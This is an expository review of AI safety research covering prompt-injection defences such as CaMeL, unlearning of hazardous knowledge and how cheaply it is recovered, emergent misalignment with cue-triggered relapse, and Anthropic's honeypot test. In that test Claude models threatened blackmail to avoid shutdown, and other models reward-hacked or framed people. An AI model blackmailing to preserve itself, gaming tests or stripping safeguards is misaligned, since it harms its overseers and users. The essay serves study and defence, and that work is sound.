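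*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Only trusted information, such as the user's request, determines which actions the agent can take and in what order. A plan may contain branches, such as "if the notes mention a deadline, create a reminder". Outside text can affect which branch the agent follows, but it can't create a new one.

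An attacker could still try to corrupt the data within a legitimate plan. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to whichever address the notes give, a false address in the notes would redirect the email without changing the program. CaMeL therefore labels every piece of data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that these labels record where the data came from and who may read it. Before each tool use, the software checks the labels against security policies. A policy might forbid sending private data to an address that came from an untrusted document.

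This protection is much stronger than a filter's because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But it doesn't ensure that the summary is true, and someone has to write policies that fit the situation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies a larger limitation. The steps of some tasks are in the untrusted material, as when a user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in a colleague's document. The planner can't write a program for that task without reading the document, which would break the guarantee.

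*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a case like this, from rerunning CaMeL with the policy checks switched off. The researchers asked for an agent that would read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could use any of the tools to carry out whatever instruction it found. The software followed this plan faithfully, and two attacks succeeded because the plan allowed almost anything.

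The same experiments show how much the policies matter. In one category of attacks, 138 of 141 succeeded with the checks off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer of the users' tasks, which the paper calls a "utility collapse". Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness in CaMeL's original evaluation as comparatively modest. Both descriptions could be right, since the loss depends on the policies and on how well the planning model writes programs.

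CaMeL's original evaluation also counted two successful injections, despite the system's guarantee. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, one was a payment requested in a document, a kind of case that CaMeL explicitly excludes. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark's automatic scoring wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack. Neither broke the guarantee, but the failure rate alone would not have shown that.

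The guarantee also covers only a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one of which gave the other two their tasks. Text from a database was untrusted when the first agent received it, but that agent included it in a request to another agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. A hidden instruction in the database could therefore change the last agent's plan, although each agent was secure by itself. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels.

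On the researchers' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Reporting only the 0.2% could have made separate CaMeL agents look nearly perfect, even though the researchers had already built an attack that got through. Multi-CaMeL blocks that attack but completes somewhat fewer tasks than separate CaMeL agents do. The loss was modest for the strongest of the five models tested and tended to be larger for the weaker ones.

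## Unlearning dangerous knowledge and its return

CaMeL and Anthropic's classifiers protect a model only when people use it through the surrounding software. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. Machine unlearning is meant to build the protection into the model itself. A developer trains a finished model further until it no longer answers questions on a chosen subject, such as dangerous biology. If this removes the knowledge itself, a jailbreak can't extract it.

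Research on unlearning began with privacy law and requests to delete personal data. Using it to remove knowledge about weapons has since become more pressing. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave research on unlearning a shared test, named for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy". The first release had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and a later one had 3,668. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Publishing questions about the most dangerous material would have helped attackers, so experts wrote questions about closely related knowledge.

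The paper also introduced an unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU changes the activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. Let h(t) be the activations at one chosen layer for token t, and h₀(t) the activations of the original model. Training then minimises

loss = average of |h(t) − c u|² over dangerous text + α × average of |h(t) − h₀(t)|² over ordinary text

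Here u is a random direction fixed during training, c sets how far to push, and α sets the weight of the second part. The first part drives the activations on dangerous text towards a large, meaningless value that later layers cannot process. The second part keeps the activations on ordinary text from Wikipedia as they were. Li and colleagues found that adjusting three neighbouring layers was enough, so RMU leaves the weights in all other layers unchanged.

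Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. The last two columns cover two of the 57 subjects in MMLU, the test of academic knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
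| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Scores on the dangerous questions fell most of the way to chance, and the MMLU average dropped by only one or two points. MMLU scores in virology and computer security fell much more. Zephyr lost 84% of its margin over guessing on WMDP biology and 97% on ordinary virology. The second figure is rough because the virology test is short, but RMU clearly did not separate dangerous virology from the textbook kind. College biology fell much less, from 68.1% to 63.2%.

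This loss came partly from a choice about training data. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers to show the model what to keep, but RMU worked better with unrelated text, because biology papers risked reteaching the model what it was supposed to forget. They also decided not to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. They suggested that companies let approved researchers who need the lost knowledge use the original model.

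The paper plainly reports the damage to the model's knowledge of virology and computer security, in a figure caption and in the conclusion. The abstract of an earlier version mentions only that general capabilities "in areas such as biology and computer science" survived. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, also called *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes accuracy on general knowledge as "nearly untouched" and adds that "even jailbreaking fails to elicit hazardous information". The evidence for the jailbreaking claim was an automated attack on two questions, which worked on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but produced gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500.

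Li and colleagues did not expect RMU to survive further training, and in their own test it did not. They excluded that case because a company with a closed model can apply unlearning as the last step before release. Yet they open their discussion section by stating that unlearning reduces risk "for both closed-source and open-source models", and write in an appendix caption that "RMU does not mitigate risks from open-source models".

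### How much of the knowledge came back

Within seven months, two groups had tested whether the knowledge was still in the weights. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared RMU with another unlearning method, NPO, and with ordinary refusal training on the same subjects. The paper's figures for Zephyr-7B on WMDP biology are below. The original model scored 64.4%.

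| Method | After the safety training | Highest score in the main comparison | MMLU (58.1% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 49.7% |

RMU had the smallest alignment tax and was the easiest to reverse. NPO was harder to reverse in this comparison but lost six points of general knowledge. In a further experiment, the dangerous knowledge returned in full under all three methods. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as refusal training does, though RMU left fewer traces of the answers in the model's intermediate activations.

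These testers had full access to the weights, which RMU was never designed to withstand, so the results do not show that a customer of a closed model could have done the same. But one attack, once designed, changed only the prompt, and it brought RMU's score back to 53.9%. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that jailbreaking fails.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed their test so that a model could do well only by using facts it had kept. They checked this on invented birthdays, which a model that had never seen them could not answer much better than chance. They tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and calculated

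recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same attack

For knowledge from pre-training, the rate was at least 88% for every method that kept general performance within 5% of the original. This slightly overstates the attack's success, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8% after the attack. That is 79% of the way from chance (25%) to the original score, so the attack would still have recovered most of the knowledge.

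Accepting a higher alignment tax did not make unlearning permanent. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on knowledge they wanted to keep dropped to 25%, the forgotten facts still came back. The one exception was facts they had taught the model shortly before unlearning, in an extra round of fine-tuning. For these facts, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. Many unlearning studies use facts taught this way, so their results may make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pre-training.

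By then, other researchers had built safeguards designed to survive tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which trains models against simulated attacks, and described it as the first method robust "under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider". That evaluation used 28 attacks of up to 5,000 training steps. Models protected by another safeguard, RepNoise, had reportedly still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on as many as 10,000 harmful examples.

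Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested both safeguards in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using only the kinds of attack that the original papers claimed to resist. Small changes to the test still made the safeguards much less effective, and sometimes chance variation between runs was enough to do so. The official code for RepNoise had turned randomness off, so its published result effectively came from a single run.

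Qi and colleagues did not dismiss the two methods, which may still make attacks harder. They asked developers to make narrower claims, like burglary ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know what the safe was tested against and don't assume it is unbreakable.

### Suppressing knowledge and removing it

Deeb and Roger gave removal an exact definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a second world in which it was founded in 1949, and a model trained there in the same way. If unlearning has removed this fact, the weights of the two models should not differ in any way that reveals the year. In symbols,

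I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, and U(θ) is the weights afterwards. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A method that only makes the model unwilling or unable to state the year leaves I above zero. This is suppression, and it can be undone because the answer is still in the weights. Tests can reveal suppression, but they can never quite prove removal because a better attack might still recover the answer.

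RMU seems mostly to suppress dangerous knowledge, though it also seems to have some deeper effect. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, found that the method works mainly by flooding the model with "junk" when a dangerous subject comes up. Without the junk, the model became mostly coherent again and recovered a significant proportion of the knowledge, but not all of it.

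Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety does not strictly require removing dangerous knowledge, and a company that controls every use of its model may need only to suppress the knowledge, making it hard enough to reach. Suppression is a weak protection for open-weight models. They recommend that researchers state whether a method is meant to remove knowledge or suppress it.

Some later papers use more careful wording. *K-Bench* (2026) warns that methods that don't change the weights may suppress a model's outputs "while leaving the underlying representation intact". *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses WMDP to measure how well a method suppresses hazardous content. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) likewise says that the benchmark measures "suppression of hazardous knowledge", although two sentences later it treats a lower score as a sign of "stronger forgetting". *We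 Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) addresses the dispute over terms in its title.

The way papers measure unlearning has changed less than the way they describe it. Both papers that use WMDP report low scores on it and well-preserved scores on MMLU, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses those two scores to present its method as an improvement on RMU. Łucki and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can have excellent scores of this kind and still retain nearly all the knowledge it was supposed to unlearn. Qi and colleagues also found that WMDP accuracy was sometimes unrelated to whether a model had unlearned a subject.

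Suppressed knowledge can also return without an attack. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, to run it on cheaper hardware. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when the weights are stored in 4 bits, which matters to any regulator who accepts unlearning as evidence of safety. The paper offers a method whose unlearning better survives compression, but states that it is not "a complete solution to knowledge removal". Its experiments use only multiple-choice questions.

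### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

A model cannot reproduce dangerous knowledge it never learned, so one safeguard is to filter dangerous text out of the training data. In 2024, Deeb and Roger called it impractical to filter the data and retrain, because there is so much of it. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering adds less than 1% to the training computation for a developer who is about to train a new model anyway.

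Their filter works in two stages, like Anthropic's more efficient classifiers. A simple search flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents pass immediately, and a small language model screens the rest for removal. A stricter version skips the second stage and removes every flagged document, which amounts to 8.4% of the documents in the main training set.

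How much useful knowledge filtering removes is harder to judge, because the finding of no loss covers only *unrelated* capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much, and a rule that removes any document with two suspicious words will remove many ordinary medical texts. RMU's effect on virology suggests checking neighbouring subjects for the damage. Developers also have to choose the filter before training, so they cannot apply it to an existing model.

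The filtered models are far more durable. They withstood 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had. But those steps covered only 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the models' original training. The models were also small and fairly weak. The researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and none of the models had the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

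The main weakness is still that a model can use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking partly prevented this, but not when the attacker also retrained the model. Every method that relies on keeping a model ignorant has this weakness, which matters more now that agents routinely search the web.

Two other approaches try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights that people receive. One is distillation after unlearning, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of an unlearned one. The new model doesn't inherit the unlearned model's weights, where the suppressed knowledge is. The developer has to pay for a second round of training, and any dangerous knowledge that still appears in the unlearned model's answers can pass to the new model.

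The other approach confines dangerous knowledge to particular parameters, which the developer can then delete. According to *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), earlier versions of this idea required training from scratch, because in a finished model the knowledge is already spread throughout the weights. The paper proposes a method for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few for each token. The method is meant to move the hazardous knowledge, after training, into experts that a developer can remove. A company could then keep the complete model for vetted virologists and release a version without those experts. The protection would depend on how much hazardous knowledge remained in the shared parameters, and a user could still supply the missing facts in a prompt.

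### What it costs to undo a safeguard

Researchers have usually measured a safeguard's durability by the number of training steps it survives. *TamperTest*, a testing framework from 2026, tracks a model's safety and capability throughout an attack instead of checking only before and after. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, also from 2026, argues that retraining is the wrong focus. People who run a model on their own computers can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with much less effort than retraining takes, so a safeguard that survives thousands of training steps may still be easy to bypass.

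Steps are also a poor guide to price. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the EA Forum, estimates that the 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' test cost about $200 in computing. This was the largest attack of that kind they tried, so undoing the filter might cost more. The essay then asks how expensive an attack must be today to stay beyond an attacker's budget for several years while computing gets cheaper:

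cost needed today = budget × (yearly fall in cost)^years

If better hardware alone makes computing 1.4 times cheaper each year, keeping the cost of an attack above $10,000 for three years requires a safeguard that costs about $27,000 to break now. If training methods also keep getting more efficient at their recent rate, the cost of an attack falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, and the safeguard must cost about $740,000 to break now. On these assumptions, safeguards in open-weight models mainly give people time to prepare other defences. The essay adds that making a biological weapon involves many other expenses, and anyone who can afford those may not be deterred by $10,000 of computing.

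The outlook would be better if larger models were much harder to retrain. If a model with 7 billion parameters costs $200 to break, one with 70 billion would have to cost about 137 times as much, even under the slower decline, which means the cost would have to grow slightly faster than the square of the model's size. The cost could instead grow slowly, because larger models learn from fewer examples and can work out missing facts from related ones. The essay's author knew of no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with model size.

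## Repairs for emergent misalignment that hid the problem

Like dangerous knowledge, bad behaviour can return after training suppresses it. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow fault starts behaving badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose solutions contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

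Insecure code is only one cause of emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI got the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious or sarcastic characters who would give it, along with their other habits. They found a "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o's activations. Pushing the original model along it caused misalignment, and pushing the fine-tuned models the other way reduced it.

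### Three repairs and their first results

The simplest repair is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but not until 75% of the code examples were bad. With only 5% bad examples, the toxic persona direction was already more active, although the model scored 0% for misalignment on their test questions.

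A second repair is to train the misaligned model further on good data. About 120 examples of secure code brought GPT-4o's misalignment score down to 0.1%, which reflected a single ambiguous answer. Good health advice, which is unrelated to code, brought it down to 0.5%. According to the abstract, a few hundred harmless samples are enough to restore alignment "efficiently". The results section qualifies this. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level, and the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code.

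The third repair, inoculation prompting, leaves the bad examples in place. Anthropic presents it as an alternative to better oversight of the training data, which can be difficult or expensive. The developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to each training example, and removes it when people use the model. For example, in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" (a system prompt is an instruction the developer places before the conversation). When they removed the prompt after training, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general habits.

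The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked the same way against emergent misalignment from three datasets. The models still learned the narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, but mostly behaved well elsewhere. Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), used the method against flattery, toxic language and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes only the test cases). *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* later reported that emergent misalignment fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters.

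Anthropic tried the method under more realistic conditions. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported on models that had learned reward hacking in the company's production training and had become misaligned in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues' account, telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic had begun using the technique to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried to repair the misalignment later with RLHF. It disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tests.

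Tan and colleagues had seen a similar problem with inoculation. They inoculated a model while training it on insecure code, but the system prompt "You write secure code" brought the misalignment back. They called this surprising and noted that inoculated behaviour was relatively easy to bring out, though their abstract doesn't mention this. The original subtitle of their paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, says that the method "can suppress" traits. The version listed by the ICLR conference says that it "can reduce trait expression", which fits the results better.

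### Clean on standard tests, misaligned with a cue

In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues tested all three repairs. They asked each model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, sampled 100 answers to each, and had AI judges mark them. They repeated the test with cues that resembled the bad training data. For insecure code, the main cue was a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string.

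| Repair | Model | Misaligned answers, standard test | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% on three selected questions |
| Mixing: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Mixing: 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
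| The same | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | about 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

The cue for the recipes was any mention of fish or the sea. The GPT-4o model in the first row gave no misaligned answers to a bored user, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, so that standard test would also have missed the misalignment. The appendix shows, however, that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous, although the main text says that ordinary questions drew none at any mixing level.

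The last row is much closer to a real fix. A rate of 0.41% is about 10 answers in 2,400, and substantial misalignment appeared on only two of the eight questions. According to the abstract, mixing and further training "both produce conditional misalignment", the paper's term for misalignment that appears only with a cue. This is misleading about further training, which greatly reduced misalignment even with the cue present. The result still shows a flaw in the standard test, which found about a tenth as many misaligned answers as the test with the cue.

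These experiments gave the models unusually clear cues. Every fish recipe was poisonous, and the harmless data mixed with the insecure code was general chat, not secure code. A model could therefore learn to behave badly when a prompt involves fish or code and well otherwise. Messier data might produce weaker triggers. The experiments also suggest that harmless data should resemble the bad data, as the secure code in Wang and colleagues' repair did.

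### Triggers left by inoculation

Inoculation left triggers that are harder to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. Misalignment returned with system prompts as harmless as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", at rates of up to 31% depending on the prompt. The harmless prompts did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

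The most extreme result came from a dataset that hid 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography among about 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a request used the same format as those answers. The researchers then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In seven of them, the rate fell to 1% or less without a system prompt but was nearly 100% when the inoculation prompt was restored. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also led models to give their name as Hitler at substantial rates. Results differed widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, only wording very close to that prompt acted as a trigger.

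Riché and Warncke (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Training with any fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can tie what the model learns to that prompt. Some of the apparent benefit of inoculation may therefore come from removing the prompt before the test, which can also weaken good behaviour learned from the same data. Varying the wording of the prompt sometimes restored the good behaviour, but often brought back the bad behaviour too.

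Anthropic's production training differs from these experiments in ways that probably help. Its models learn from their own answers, while most of Dubiński and colleagues' models learned from answers written by others. To test this difference, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they restored the prompt, 21.6% of answers to the eight open questions were misaligned if another model had written the training data, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written it. Similar and opposite prompts no longer triggered misalignment when GPT-4.1 had written the data. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

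Anthropic's models also write out their reasoning during training. Including such reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.1's training data lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. In their discussion, Dubiński and colleagues report a drop from 18.4% to 3.1%, but the 18.4% figure comes from a separate experiment with different training answers, so the reasoning accounts for only a small part of that drop.

Another difference, Mallen writes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, is that general inoculation prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific ones for fine-tuning, and writing those requires knowing in advance how the model will cheat. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so their results do not show whether inoculation has left triggers in Claude. The 75–90% reduction does not rule them out either, because Anthropic measured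 it without the training prompt.

### Is a conditional fault still an improvement?

Dubiński and colleagues accept that these repairs "may still be beneficial" if developers know their limits. One way to test this is to estimate how often a model would misbehave overall. If a share s of conversations contain a cue, then

overall rate = s × (rate with a cue) + (1 − s) × (rate without one)

Betley and colleagues' original GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time without a coding cue and 65% of the time with one. For the model trained on 20% insecure code, the rates were at most 0.4% and 22.3%. That is a large improvement even if every conversation contains a cue. If only 5% do, the overall rate falls from about 22% to 1.5%. The two studies used somewhat different cues, and the questions were chosen to provoke misbehaviour, so these figures are not forecasts for ordinary use.

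The Hitler models are a harder case because inoculation raised the rate from 31% to nearly 100% when the inoculation prompt was present. If the rate is zero without that prompt or an equally strong trigger, inoculation does more harm than good only when more than 31% of conversations contain one. Few users would type such a prompt by chance, but a business that builds a role-playing app could put something similar in every conversation's system prompt.

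The reply is right about failure rates, but it is weaker as an argument for releasing the model. A developer who sees 20% misaligned answers on a standard test will probably not release the model, but one who sees 0% may release it as a coding assistant, where the cues are common. The repair would then have increased the harm even though it lowered the failure rate. Unlike evaluation awareness, this doesn't require the model to detect that it is being tested. It only requires a test that lacks the cue.

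Developers who know which training examples were bad can add matching cues to their tests, though they could often delete the examples instead. Developers who don't know are unlikely to guess the cues, but measurements inside the model might help them. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona direction, which rose early with 5% bad data, also became more active in a reward-hacking model that scored 0% on their main misalignment test.

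### Repairs that deal with the trigger

Later work has replicated the problem in smaller models. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated Qwen2.5-7B against five kinds of bad advice. On average, 1.2% of answers were misaligned without a system prompt and 48.1% with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The second figure partly reflects obedience, since that prompt openly asks for malice. Across other prompts, similarity to the model's internal state during inoculated training predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity of wording did (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.67). This could help developers who still have the inoculated training data choose which prompts to test.

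One promising repair trains the model to behave well when the trigger, here the inoculation prompt, is present. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, collected up to 200 answers that an inoculated model gave without the prompt, then trained the model to give the same answers with it. On a dataset of dangerous sports advice, this reduced misalignment with the prompt from between 28.9% and 40.4% in three models to nearly zero. The same amount of training on ordinary instructions helped only partly, which supports the idea that harmless data has to include the trigger. The repair also worked on paraphrases of the prompt and indirect hints. The strongest openly malicious prompts still had some effect, and the researchers call the repair "partial in the worst case".

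Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, build a similar contrast into the original training. They set aside a small group of clean examples, 5% of the data, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. They gave these examples varied harmless prompts and used the inoculation prompt only for the rest. In all six set-ups, less bad behaviour leaked out than with ordinary inoculation when prompts did not ask for it, and on average the models kept more of the wanted behaviour. The models still behaved badly when explicitly asked to. The method depends on careful sorting, because bad examples mislabelled as clean increased the leakage considerably.

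O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) had less success with the method in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. Before fine-tuning, they taught a model that unsafe behaviour belongs to a context marked by an invented word. This reduced misalignment on unrelated matters from 41% to 17% in a 120-billion-parameter model. However, it did not outperform ordinary inoculation or work reliably in a smaller and a larger model, and related prompts could still trigger misalignment. The abstract reports the main weaknesses alongside the benefit.

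Making a model resistant to emergent misalignment beforehand may be easier than repairing it afterward. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, OpenAI's Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to traits such as truthfulness and caution. When they later trained the model to give bad medical answers, its alignment scores fell less than a comparison model's. They say only that the method "may partially mitigate" emergent misalignment.

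*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that another defence, which edits the model's weights, also failed under a trigger prompt. It argues that anyone who claims a fix should provide evidence that the misalignment was removed rather than suppressed, much as Deeb and Roger asked of unlearning.

Inoculation adapters are meant to confine bad behaviour to a part that developers can detach. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first trained a small set of added weights to misbehave. They attached and froze these weights while a second set learned the actual task from mixed data, then discarded the first set. In three set-ups where inoculation prompting had created surprising triggers, the simplest version of the method created none that the researchers could find. An automated search with many other prompts also found no new triggers,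 which they describe as weak evidence. But this version kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did. Two variants kept more, but one produced a few weak triggers and the other produced several clear ones.

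## Anthropic's report that Claude no longer blackmails

A developer can also hide a fault by training a model on situations like the ones that revealed it. Anthropic tried this kind of training with one of its most discussed tests of AI agents, and later published its reasons for preferring other methods. In the 2025 test, a model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails show that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to expose the affair to prevent the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

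The scenario is one of a group of tests for agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent pursues its own aims against its user's instructions. Each test is a honeypot, an invented situation that offers the model a harmful way to reach its goal. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that its newer models no longer chose the harmful option.

### One result in several wordings

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, an article for general readers, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 achieved "a perfect score" on the evaluation, and that these models "never engage in blackmail". According to a footnote, Sonnet 4.5, released shortly before Haiku 4.5, scored well under 1% but not quite zero, and six other models scored zero. The footnote adds that the more recent models' training text may have contained information about the test. A model that has read about the blackmail scenario could recognise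 it and behave well for that reason.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer technical post with almost the same title as the public article, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe their methods as "only part of the solution" and write that a score of 0% is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". The public article ends by calling the alignment of highly intelligent models an unsolved problem and acknowledging that Anthropic's audits cannot yet rule out catastrophic actions by Claude.

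Press reports of the announcement differed. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reported that "the problem is now considered solved". The Jerusalem Post wrote that Anthropic regarded the advances as necessary steps rather than a completed solution, which is much closer to both posts.

Anthropic was more guarded about Haiku 4.5 when it released the model in October 2025. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* omits full results for the agentic misalignment tests because the model so often remarked that it was probably in a test, which had "largely invalidated" the three scenarios. The card describes the model's behaviour as almost perfect, with a handful of bad edge cases in which it may have misunderstood the situation. One scenario was about murder and another about framing someone for financial crimes, so the edge cases may not have included any blackmail. But "almost perfect" in October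 is hard to reconcile with "a perfect score" in May, unless the results come from different versions of the tests.

The card also explains that a good score gave little assurance, although a poor one would have been alarming. Seven months later, the public article used the same model's good score as the start of an unbroken record.

### Training on near-copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail because safety training had left a gap, not because training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Most of that safety training consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools that agents use, so in an unfamiliar situation the models fell back on what they had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one honeypot, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude,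 which fits this explanation.

The obvious remedy was to train on the missing kind of situation. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of honeypots similar to those in the test, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which the model had behaved well. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behaviour across three honeypots, which test for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

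| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The small effect in the second row surprised the researchers, since every example showed a model refusing nearly the same temptation. For the third row, they generated the answers with an added instruction in the system prompt. The most effective version asked the model to be open about its uncertainty, object to unjust rules, and leave the final decision to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so Sonnet 4 learned from the more thoughtful answers without seeing it. The behaviour was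 good in both datasets, and the results were similar when the researchers made all the datasets the same size, so the difference between 15% and 3% is fairly good evidence that the reasoning mattered.

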